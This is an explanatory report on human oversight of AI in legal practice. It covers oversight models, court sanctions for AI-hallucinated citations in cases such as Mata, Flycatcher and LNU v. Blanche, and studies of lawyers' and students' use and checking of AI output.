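# Human oversight of AI in legal practice and the pace of lawmaking

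## What does it mean for a person to control an AI system?

Human oversight of AI means the arrangements that let a person understand, check, correct or stop an AI system's work. It matters in legal practice because most lawyers now use AI, the systems change within months, and the law still holds a named person responsible for whatever reaches a client or a court. But a person can be responsible for a system's work without being able to control it.

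Suppose a company has asked a court to throw out a lawsuit, and the lawyer on the other side has to write a brief, the document that sets out her client's arguments. She types the facts into a generative AI system, which is one that produces new text, images or other content in answer to an instruction. It returns twelve pages with citations to earlier cases, which she edits, signs and files. If one of the cited cases does not exist, the brief contains a hallucination, which is false content that AI presents as fact. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports over 2,293 such incidents in one public database.

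At least five parties had some control over that brief. The lawyer chose the instruction and the edits, and she could have thrown the draft away. She also signed it, and anyone who signs a court filing vouches that someone has checked its contents after reasonable inquiry, which is called certification by signature. Her firm picked the tool and decides how much time she can spend checking its output. The court sets the terms on which it accepts documents. In March 2026, for example, New York's court system adopted a policy that permits AI and offers judges a model rule requiring users to review AI-assisted filings carefully and make sure they contain no invented cases. The model's supplier trained it and can change it between briefs. The legislature can impose duties on all the others, including the supplier.

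The lawyer has nearly complete control over the document but almost none over the system that wrote it. That may be enough for a brief, since a bad draft does no harm until someone files it. It is much less reassuring with an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of actions, such as searching, sending messages or editing files, with little step-by-step instruction. The overseer can't veto an email that the agent has already sent to the opposing side.

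Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also treat oversight as work spread over staff, management, regulators and government. They add that an organisation must deliberately assign particular people to oversight and train them. Many law firms do not meet that standard. Heidrick (2026), in *AI Adoption Is Outpacing How Firms Manage It*, reports that 54% of firms have no structured AI training and only 9% have a written policy that they actively enforce. Heidrick works for 8am, which sells software to law firms and so has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the gap, but the figures come from a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals.

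### In, on and over the loop

Descriptions of oversight usually start with the human's position relative to the AI system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes the three usual positions and how each fails.

A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect. The standard legal example is the lawyer who reads and signs the brief. Darapaneni et al. conclude that this is the strongest form of control and the slowest, and that it becomes rubber-stamping as the volume of output grows.

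A human on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions. Suppose a company's legal department lets AI compare incoming confidentiality agreements with its standard terms, accept the ordinary ones and send the odd ones to a lawyer. She can handle far more contracts this way. But her attention fades over a long queue. She also depends on the system to pick the right exceptions, because she never sees a dangerous clause that it classes as ordinary.

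A human over the loop sets the goals and reviews results in bulk. Litigators have worked this way for years when they must hand over every relevant document from a very large collection. Software sorts the documents, and the lawyers measure how well it did. Williams explains that they can do this because the collection is fixed, which lets them estimate recall (the share of the relevant documents that the software found) and precision (the share of its selections that are relevant). A generated brief is a single piece of writing with no such collection to measure against, and a good result on one brief does not establish that the next is sound. Bulk review also tends to reveal harm to an individual late, which matters if the one misplaced document is a client's confidential letter.

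Darapaneni and colleagues recommend layering the three according to the stakes, with individual approval kept for the decisions that matter most. Lawyers seem to want more than that. In Relativity's *Most Legal Professionals Say AI Has Not Yet Changed Hiring* (2026), 67% of respondents named human approval as a required safeguard for agents, the most common answer. But according to Darapaneni and colleagues, nobody can approve every step when an agent takes many of them over a long task. Approval has to apply to kinds of action instead. Perhaps the respondents meant only this kind of approval, with a lawyer consenting before anything is sent out.

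Oversight is more complicated when the overseer is also the user. In a factory or a cockpit, the overseer may have no other job, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users of chatbots and agents are expected to oversee them too. For example, a lawyer who wants a brief finished by five o'clock is also expected to inspect it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

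A person can be in the loop without being able to do anything useful there. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight. It argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. This means she can change the outcome, knows enough to see when and how to change it, is able to act on her own decision, and wants to do the job properly.

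Causal power is the easiest to fake. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a procedure in which nobody considers the overseer's objections. A law firm's AI officer who can read the usage logs but cannot suspend the tool lacks causal power despite the title. People seem to notice when they lack it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment with a simulated drone, overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about the situation and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. This is evidence of how people see their own role, but it does not measure how much control they had.

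The signing lawyer plainly has causal power over her brief, but her epistemic access is weaker. She can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists. But as Williams observes, nothing in the text points to a binding precedent that the draft omits, so she can find it only by redoing the research. Her access may also be second-hand. The Swedish news site Realtid reports in *Var tredje junior jurist rädd att förlora jobbet till AI* that, according to a November 2026 Bloomberg Law survey of 1,082 lawyers, junior lawyers (associates) do much of the checking of AI output. Partners have always signed work that juniors prepared, but a partner could ask the junior why she relied on a case. Now both of them may be looking at reasoning that neither produced.

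The self-control that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer can fail when the person is exhausted or the task is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The volume of work can also wear down a willing checker. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded exam answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this approach ineffective and frustrating.

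Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes this worse. It grows as the system becomes more reliable, because it is sensible to pay less attention to a tool that is nearly always right. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Experiments on human checking can test how often lawyers do this.

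An overseer can have all of this and still want the wrong thing. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must both correct unfair rankings and invite only the best candidates. A lawyer working for a fixed fee is in a similar position, because every hour of checking reduces the firm's profit. Accountability does not reliably fix this, because an overseer who must write a report each time she overrides the system may let a doubtful output through to avoid writing one.

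Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, and that fitting intentions then make her effective. They warn against carrying this definition straight into law, and the warning is needed here because a signature binds a lawyer whether or not she had the knowledge to catch the mistake. Courts can reasonably defend this rule on the grounds that the signature is meant to make her acquire the knowledge first, and that she should not file a brief she cannot check. This defense works well for an invented case, less well for a missing precedent, where adequate checking would mean doing the whole job again, and worse still for actions an agent has already completed. Gaube and colleagues call it an illusion of control when people are given responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

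### How many lawyers and judges use AI

Most lawyers now use AI, but the published figures range from about 60% to over 90%, depending on who was surveyed. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) gives 62%, up from 30% two years earlier. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) draws on responses from more than 700 lawyers. Relativity, which sells legal AI, reported 80.5% in November 2026, and LexisNexis, another vendor, reported 94% among 543 British legal professionals in *Scaling up*. The Texas figure probably best reflects ordinary practitioners, since a bar association reaches small practices and has no product to sell, though lawyers interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

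Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of law firm attorneys use AI at least weekly, and that the share who use it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. Firm-wide adoption is lower but growing faster. Blake's *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (2026) reports that 28% of US firms with 20 or more lawyers have fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year before. Among firms with 150 or more lawyers, the figure is 56%. Of those large firms, 95% have clear policies for AI in client matters, compared with 26% of lawyers who practise alone, so firm-level control is weakest for lawyers who also have no colleague to check their work.

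Judges are more cautious. Williams cites a survey in which more than 60% of 112 federal judges reported using at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research. In Relativity's data, half of the state judges use AI rarely or never, and about one in five forbid their staff to use it. Courts still receive filings that appear to contain AI-generated text. In a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, a detector flagged text as AI-generated in roughly 1% of those from 2023 and about 18% of those from 2026. Detectors make mistakes, and people without lawyers wrote some of the complaints, but error is unlikely to explain a rise that large.

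The main uses of AI in Law360's survey are legal research, correspondence, and drafting and summarising documents, and contract review is growing quickly. Agents are newer, and Joe Stephens, a public defender and law professor, writes in Bloomberg Law's *ABA Highlights AI's Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026) that an American Bar Association task force sees the field moving from document summarisation and extraction toward agents that handle complex tasks with little human help.

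Reliability is harder to state. Williams cites tests in which general-purpose models answered 58% to 82% of case-law questions incorrectly, and specialised research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those tests used systems from 2023 and 2024, and today's models are far stronger, but the evidence has not improved as fast. Existing studies each measure particular tools at one moment, and they do not grade how serious the errors are or how likely a reader is to notice them. A lawyer in late 2026 therefore has a much better tool than two years ago, but little basis for judging how far to trust it on her own kind of case.

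### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The problem also affects training. In the Bloomberg Law article on the bar association's task force, Stephens says educators admit that half of a first-year AI course may be irrelevant by the time the student takes the bar exam.

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic explanation of why legislating earlier is difficult, now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, people have built their work around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

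Legal AI has already moved some way towards the later stage. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that all 40 firms with at least 500 attorneys that gave details used legal-specific AI tools in 2025. The dilemma constrains some of those who share control more than others. New York's courts adopted their filing policy in March 2026, and it took effect on June 1. A court can change what a signature certifies within months, but a firm that has rebuilt its research and drafting around one supplier's model will find that choice much harder to undo.

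## Who answers when a lawyer's AI makes a mistake?

Usually only the lawyer who signed the document is held responsible. Her firm sometimes shares the penalty, and occasionally her client loses more than either of them. In US federal trial courts, the starting point is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which is decades older than generative AI and does not mention it.

### What a signature certifies under Rule 11

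Rule 11 requires a lawyer to sign every brief and motion in a civil case, and a party without a lawyer signs their own. By presenting the paper, the signer certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as delay, and that its factual claims are supported by evidence or probably will be. The signer also certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. An argument that relies on an invented case doesn't meet this last requirement, because a fake opinion is not existing law.

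A lawyer who signs a brief vouches only for what she knows and believes after an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances. She does not guarantee that the brief is right, so she is not at fault if she researches carefully and loses. But the standard is objective, so a sincere belief that the chatbot was right is not enough. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Comm. Enterprises* (1991), Justice O'Connor applied this standard even to clients who sign court papers themselves.

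What counts as reasonable varies with the circumstances, but lawyers must at least read the cases they rely on. Judge Failla repeated this appeals court holding in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a February 2026 ruling from a federal court in New York. Lack of time is no excuse, and a lawyer who can't verify a citation has to leave it out.

Either the opponent or the court can start the sanctions process. Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the opponent must first serve a request for sanctions on the filer and wait 21 days. If the filer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the request never goes to the judge. When the court acts on its own, it orders the lawyer to show cause, which means to explain why the conduct described in the order did not break the rule. The lawyer then has no 21-day period to withdraw or correct the paper.

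Failla warns that a judge who acts on her own motion may be accuser, fact-finder and sentencer at once. Courts in her part of the country therefore require a finding of bad faith before a judge can punish anyone this way, and carelessness alone isn't enough. This leaves a smaller gap for honest but lazy lawyers than it seems to, because bad faith includes conscious avoidance, where someone knows that a thing is probably true and deliberately avoids finding out. A lawyer who knows that AI invents cases and files its work unread comes close to that, and every year it is harder for lawyers to claim they didn't know about invented cases.

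Justia's *Rule 11* requires courts to hold a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. A court can't fine a client for the lawyer's bad legal arguments. Any sanction must be limited to what will deter the lawyer, or others in the same position, from repeating the violation.

State courts have their own rules, and some are harder on clients. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that in LeTennier, a lawyer paid a $5,000 penalty for AI hallucinations, and the lawyer and client each paid $2,500 more for pursuing a frivolous appeal. The American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that in another case, Ader, the court made the clients and their lawyers compensate the other side for the delay that fake quotations had caused.

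### ABA Formal Opinion 512

Rule 11 covers only papers submitted to a court. Most legal work, such as advice, contracts and negotiation, never reaches a court, and the rules of professional conduct govern it instead. The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules that the states adopt in their own versions. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, explains how the model rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is not binding by itself, but courts and state bars draw on it.

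A lawyer's responsibility starts with competence. She needs a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and can't do, though not technical expertise, and she has to keep that understanding current as the tools change. The duty of confidentiality requires her to work out who else might see information about a client before she types it in. If the tool learns from what users enter, she needs the client's informed consent, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

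The duty to communicate is more flexible. If a client asks whether she used AI, a lawyer must tell them, and she must raise it herself in some situations, such as when the output will influence a significant decision in the case. The opinion's guidance on duties to courts largely restates what Rule 11 and the duty of candor already require. She must check citations and arguments before filing and correct any false statement she has already made.

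Partners and other managers have a duty to supervise, so they must set clear policies on AI and train lawyers and other staff to follow them. The last duty, on fees, affects how much checking gets done. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the 15 minutes she spent instructing the tool and the time she spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved.

The opinion sets no fixed amount of checking. It says the level of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. Its main example is a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. If she has already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts herself, and found the summaries accurate, she does not necessarily have to read all the rest. Under the opinion, a tool built for legal work may also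 need less checking if the lawyer's experience gives her a reasonable basis for relying on it.

This is a sensible concession, since a lawyer who had to reread every contract would have no reason to use the tool. But a small test is weak evidence of accuracy. If she reads 20 contracts and finds no mistakes in the summaries, that result is still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a tool that gets almost 14% of contracts wrong. She would need about 300 contracts without an error to bring that figure below 1%. The test also applies only to the version she tested, and the supplier may change the model the following week.

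The concession doesn't help much with court filings either, because courts expect somebody to read every cited case, no matter how well the tool has performed.

### The first cases

The line of cases begins with Mata v. Avianca in 2023. Lawyers for a man suing an airline over an injury filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When challenged, they stood by the cases and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains. They also had to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Mata is now mostly of historical interest, because in 2023 a lawyer could still say with some plausibility that he had not known a chatbot could invent a case.

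English courts, which have no Rule 11, hold lawyers to account in other ways. In Ayinde, a homeless man's claim against a London council, the barrister's written grounds cited five cases that did not exist. ICLR's *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2025) records that the first ruling, from April 2025, concerned a wasted costs order. Such an order makes lawyers personally pay costs that their conduct has caused. The barrister and the law centre that had instructed her each had to pay £2,000.

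Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025) explains that a more senior court then considered whether to start contempt proceedings, which can end in prison. The court heard Ayinde together with a claim against Qatar National Bank, in which 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist. The solicitor in that claim had taken the research from his client, who had used AI. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings. It also said that guidance to the profession was not enough on its own, and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures to make sure lawyers follow it.

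### Flycatcher and the client who lost by default

In Flycatcher, the client suffered the worst consequences. A toy company had sued a group of online sellers over trademarks and stolen goods, and one of them, Affable Avenue, asked the court in June 2025 to dismiss the claims. A lawyer for another defendant found that Affable's brief cited at least 13 nonexistent cases and attributed quotations to eight real cases that did not contain them. Judge Failla later remarked that about a quarter of the cases did not exist, and Affable's lawyer corrected the figure to 14 out of 60, or 23%.

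The lawyer said he had put all or part of the brief through AI tools three times before filing, and he thought one of these checks might have introduced the false citations. He never read the cases himself. Judge Failla disbelieved most of his account and held that he would have broken Rule 11 even if all of it were true.

In his answer to the court's show-cause order, he compared himself to the scribes of ancient Assyria and attributed a quotation to the Mata decision that came from an article about it. While waiting for his hearing, he filed another brief that cited another nonexistent case. Failla weighed his bad faith, the harm to the other parties, the pattern of conduct, his failure to correct it and the likelihood that he would repeat it. She then entered default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on the merits of its defense.

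Rule 11 would not have let Failla fine Affable for its lawyer's legal arguments, yet Affable lost the whole case because of them. She relied on Rule 11, the court's inherent power to punish bad faith, and an old Supreme Court holding that a party is bound by what its chosen lawyer does. Affable's remaining option is presumably to sue the lawyer for malpractice, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) observes. In that second lawsuit, Affable would have to show that a competent lawyer would have got it a better result.

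### Why lying about it costs more

Two federal appeals courts have since made clear that they punish lawyers more for hiding an AI mistake than for making it. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) addressed an appeal against sanctions imposed on a lawyer for suing without investigating his client's story. The appeal succeeded, but a colleague at his firm had signed a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five serious misstatements. Some of the fabrications concerned the standard for Rule 11 sanctions. The colleague first blamed publicly available versions of the cases. When asked directly, she admitted using AI but said it had only helped to organise her arguments. The court did not believe her and fined her $2,500, adding that the sanction would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming.

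In the Ninth Circuit case *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), unlicensed law graduates wrote the briefs at a California immigration firm, and the managing lawyer signed them without checking the citations. Two of the cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyers called these typographical errors and offered real cases with similar names, but those cases did not support the argument. At the hearing, one of the lawyers denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded a few minutes later that it was possible.

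The Ninth Circuit fined both lawyers $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. For two years, the firm must state in every filing, under penalty of perjury, whether it used AI and which tool. The court based these sanctions on the appeal courts' own rules and California's conduct rules, because Rule 11 governs the trial courts. The same principle applies under both: lawyers may draft with AI, but they break the rules if they sign and file the result unchecked. The firm's ban on AI made no difference, because a lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it whatever tools the staff used.

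The clients in that case fared much better than Affable. The court had already granted their petition, which contained fake citations, in November 2025. How much a client suffers seems to depend on whether the judge can find a sanction that falls only on the lawyer, and Failla had concluded that no milder sanction would stop the lawyer before her.

Rewarding candor makes sense because a lawyer who finds a fake case in her own brief is often the only person who knows about it, and she'll be slow to come forward if admitting the error is punished as harshly as hiding it. But a lawyer who comes forward may still have to answer to the court. In 2026, a federal judge in Delaware ordered a lawyer to show cause even though he had reported his own AI errors.

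### When the firm escapes

In *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery had to decide whether a firm should answer for a partner who had signed a brief in January 2026 with fabricated quotations and misdescribed cases. After the other side pointed out the errors, he filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. He also complained that the other side should have talked to him before telling the court. Vice Chancellor Will replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer gives a court false citations.

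Her order of July 1 also required the firm to explain itself, because Delaware's version of Rule 11 makes firms jointly responsible. The firm had to describe its AI policies, training and safeguards, and to show exceptional circumstances. It did so and escaped sanctions. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) summarises the decision of November 13, in which the court accepted that the firm had barred unapproved tools since March 2023 and had required experienced lawyers to review AI output since July 2025. More than 200 employees had completed its ethics training. The partner had to pay a $2,500 fine himself.

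The firm's policy protected it from liability, which gives other firms a good reason to write one and train their people. Most still need a policy. The case is weaker evidence that policies prevent mistakes, because the false citations still got into the brief. The partner presumably knew the risk as well as anyone at the firm. He chaired its AI subcommittee and was piloting a tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He had also taken several courses on AI ethics and led the firm's own training, so the court saw no point in ordering more.

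The courts also differ on whether a signer may delegate reading the cases. All these rulings leave judgment with the signer, but the Ninth Circuit treats reading as part of that judgment and requires whoever files the brief to read the authorities personally. The Delaware court, in Legal 500's account, accepts that senior lawyers routinely use junior lawyers and paralegals to check citations, but a signer who knowingly puts AI text into a draft must still ensure that the authorities have been reviewed and support what the brief says. The difference matters to the many firms where juniors check AI output for partners, because on the Ninth Circuit's view a partner who relies on a junior's check when signing a brief has not met her obligations.

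### What the count of cases can show

Charlotin's database has grown fast. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a mailing-list post by Jones (2025), reported 212 cases on July 16, 2025. The database held 1,455 on May 17, 2026, and Vaquill found 2,184 on the page in October. It gained about four entries a day in the first period and five a day in the second, although some were older decisions that came to light late.

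Most of the US entries come from people representing themselves. Of the 1,492 entries in October, Vaquill counted 885 from this group in the downloadable data, 587 from lawyers, and a handful from experts, judges and others. Entries from lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, 2026 will end with more than twice as many as 2025.

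The database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. Some of these decisions end with a warning, and only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. If AI-assisted filings tripled in a year while detected errors doubled, detected errors per filing would fall by a third, but the database would show only the doubling. Lawyers' use of AI has grown quickly over the same period, so the count doesn't show whether they are getting more careless or more careful. Courts may also be checking filings more closely than before, which would raise the count even if nothing else changed.

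The database also omits errors that went unnoticed. In an adversarial system, the opposing lawyer is supposed to catch them, and in Flycatcher and Leiske other lawyers did. But the government's lawyers did not flag the fake cases in LNU, and in Fletcher the court raised the problem itself, three months after the brief arrived. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Sanctioned Over AI Use on Both Sides in Federal Case* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Mississippi judge sanctioned lawyers on both sides of a contract case for AI errors. When both sides rely on unchecked AI, neither is much of a check on the other. Misdescriptions of real cases are also much harder to spot than invented cases, so the database probably misses more of them.

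### Do sanctions deter?

Many people expected Mata to end this. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the software developer Willison (2025) recalls hoping in 2023 that the story would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, and calls that hope naive. Still, the rising count of cases does not prove that sanctions have failed, because the data leave out any lawyer who read about Mata and has checked every citation since. Without the fines, there might have been far more cases.

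The incentives aren't very strong, however. Among the US lawyer entries with a dollar figure, the median is $3,000. Nobody knows how often unchecked briefs lead to a payment of that size, but suppose one in a hundred did. The expected cost would be $30 a brief, less than the cost of a few minutes of a lawyer's time, while reading every cited case might take most of a day. This estimate leaves out the embarrassment and the risk of losing clients. A six-month suspension is a much stronger incentive than a fine, but it too depends on someone noticing the mistake, and on the lawyer thinking about the risk when she is tired and the brief is due.

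Better evidence would not be hard to collect. A court could check every citation in a random sample of its filings each year, whether or not anyone had complained. This would give an error rate, and comparing courts' rates before and after a prominent sanction would give some idea of whether the sanction had any effect.

### Are the old rules enough?

There are good reasons to think existing rules suffice. None of these courts needed a new law to punish anyone. The rules apply in the same way however a lawyer produced the brief, so they don't go out of date when the tools change. Rules specific to AI have had a mixed record. After Mata, individual judges issued standing orders on AI that differed in what they covered and what lawyers had to disclose. In LNU, a separate certificate would have done little, because the signer had already vouched for the brief's accuracy without checking the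 cases.

The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that decided Fletcher, drafted a rule requiring filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the result. It received 13 comments, many of which called the rule unnecessary, and in 2024 it dropped the proposal because it considered the existing rules sufficient to deter misuse. In February 2026 Elrod described that history and wrote that the problem is getting worse, which casts doubt on the prediction that the existing rules would deter enough lawyers. She did not conclude that the court should have adopted the rule, and it isn't obvious that the rule would have helped.

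Some rule-makers have since acted. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a change to one state's court rules requiring verification that the legal authorities in filings exist and are accurately cited. California legislators addressed lawyers' use of AI in a bill, SB 574.

The old rules are good at assigning blame after an error, but that does not prevent the error. By the time a court fines someone, the other side has paid its lawyers to search for cases that do not exist, and the judge has spent hours on the same search. The client may have lost the case. Professional discipline also does not apply to people without a lawyer, who make up most of the US entries, because they have no licence to suspend. Courts can make them pay costs, but many cannot afford a lawyer and have no access to the databases that lawyers use to check a case. Outside court, no opposing side checks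 an advice letter or a contract summary for mistakes, so the client may find out years later or never.

Mistakes have to be prevented before a brief is filed. Checking for invented cases could be largely automatic, since a computer can look up whether a citation leads to a real decision with the right name. Charlotin already offers such a checker, and a court could run one on every brief as it arrives and send back those that fail. The lookup needs a reliable database but not a chatbot, and Flycatcher shows the danger of trusting a chatbot with that job. The lookup would not catch a brief that misdescribes a real case, so a person still has to read and understand the case.

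## Do lawyers catch the errors when they check AI output?

Nobody has a good estimate of how often lawyers catch errors in AI output. Researchers have run several experiments in which law students work with AI, but they mostly measured the quality of the finished work and the time it took. None planted errors in AI output and counted how many a lawyer found. For now, any estimate has to combine those experiments with the tools' error rates.

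### Errors of commission and omission

Williams takes three measures from risk analysis: how often a tool fails, how much harm the failure does, and how likely someone is to catch it in time. A misspelled name is harmless. An invented case is serious but easy to find, while a misread case can do as much damage and get past several readers. A lawyer with one afternoon to check a brief should therefore spend most of it checking whether the cases say what the brief claims. Williams has no such measurements for her own tool.

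Two more figures would measure the lawyer's own appropriate reliance: the share of correct passages she accepts and the share of wrong ones she catches. Both are needed, because a lawyer who rejects everything catches every error but also rejects every correct passage. A firm's policy cannot replace these figures. In the Mississippi case where the judge sanctioned lawyers on both sides, one firm had a written rule requiring independent verification of AI output, but Williams points out that the rule did not specify how much verification the tool and the task needed.

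Williams also separates errors of commission from errors of omission. An error of commission is something wrong in the text, such as a fabricated citation, a misquotation or a misstated holding (what a court decided). A checker can compare each one with its source, so the work is finite, though it can be done more or less thoroughly. In *U.S. v. Farris*, an April 2026 appeal, the lawyer's AI-assisted briefs cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments, so looking up the case names would have found nothing wrong. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Ninth Circuit made the same point in *LNU*, saying that a competent lawyer can't just confirm that the citations are real and roughly on topic "and call it a day".

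An error of omission leaves out something, such as an important fact or a binding precedent, that a lawyer can find only by redoing the research. One New York judge has complained of "jurisdictional slippage" in AI-generated filings, meaning that they ignore the appellate decisions that bind the court. Williams concludes that a lawyer can't, even in principle, find an omission just by reviewing the output.

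An employment lawyer who has argued the same point five times will see at once that an AI draft is missing the leading case, because she researched the point herself in earlier cases. A lawyer who is new to the subject has nothing to compare the draft with.

### What the experiments measured

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis. Law students completed realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, and graders marked their work without knowing who had used it. The students with GPT-4 were much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

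Two newer tools also improved the quality of students' work. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) assigned students to work with Vincent AI, OpenAI's o1-preview or no AI. Vincent AI is a legal tool that retrieves real sources before it answers (retrieval-augmented generation), and o1-preview is an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The sample was 127 students from two universities, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks.

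This trial also looked at hallucinations, so it comes closest to testing whether people catch AI errors. Memos written with Vincent AI contained no more hallucinations than memos written without AI. But the result doesn't show whether a memo was free of hallucinations because the tool produced none or because the student removed them.

In April 2026, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz published a trial of how AI affects the people who use it. About 100 second- and third-year law students played junior lawyers who had to learn an obscure subject, restrictions that bind an object's later owners. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, written by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the four stages. The students first had 75 minutes to turn five sources into a memo explaining the rule, and one group used Google's Gemini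 2.5 Pro. Everyone then had ten minutes to answer six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources. Next, they had an hour to apply the rule to a client's problem in a second memo, again without AI, though they could consult their first memo. Finally, everyone spent 20 minutes revising the second memo with Gemini.

The AI group finished the first memo sooner and did it 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The researchers had predicted that these students would understand the law less well afterwards, but early AI use did not reduce comprehension. The AI group also did better on the client's problem, for which nobody could use AI. In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz attributes this to a stronger understanding of the legal framework. A simpler possible explanation is that the AI group had better notes, because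 they could consult the memo that Gemini had helped them write. The closed-book questions are a cleaner test of what the students understood, and the published accounts show no harm on those questions but do not show a gain.

In the last stage, which bears more directly on checking, students with weak drafts often improved them with Gemini, while students with strong drafts sometimes made them worse. Students could reject any change Gemini proposed, so the declines suggest that some accepted changes they should have refused. Some of this may be a statistical effect, since a draft that scored unusually well partly by luck will tend to score lower the next time, and no comparison group revised without AI. But Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, had already found a similar pattern in law exams, where GPT-4 helped the weakest students and lowered the scores of the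 best.

The form of AI help also matters. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 law students read complaints, the documents that start lawsuits. Students saw a one-sentence AI summary, AI-highlighted passages, both, or neither. Highlighting cut the time they took by 30% without any measured loss of quality, while the summary made no difference. Students with both were faster than those with neither, but slower than those with highlighting alone. Highlighting may work because it directs readers to the original text, while a summary gives them more to read.

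Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries for correctness. One kind of highlighting cut their review time from 148 to 83 seconds per document, and they said it made them trust the summaries more. These changes are improvements only if the reviewers still caught the mistakes, which review time doesn't measure.

### How often the tools are wrong

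The 17% to 33% error rates for specialised research tools come from a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, who tested products that are now old. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) explains that the researchers finished testing in April 2024, using more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI, for example, described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on a third.

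Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, replied that its internal tests showed a lower rate, but it did not publish them. Both companies have since released new products, and there seem to be no independent public tests of these. Farris shows that they can still go wrong, since the lawyer in that case had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

In a newer study of general chatbots, *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of them. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, fabricated 6.57%. These figures count only cases that did not exist or whose names did not match the reference, so the full error rates were higher.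 GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the next model could be better or worse, so a lawyer can't assume that an upgrade has made her tool safer for this task.

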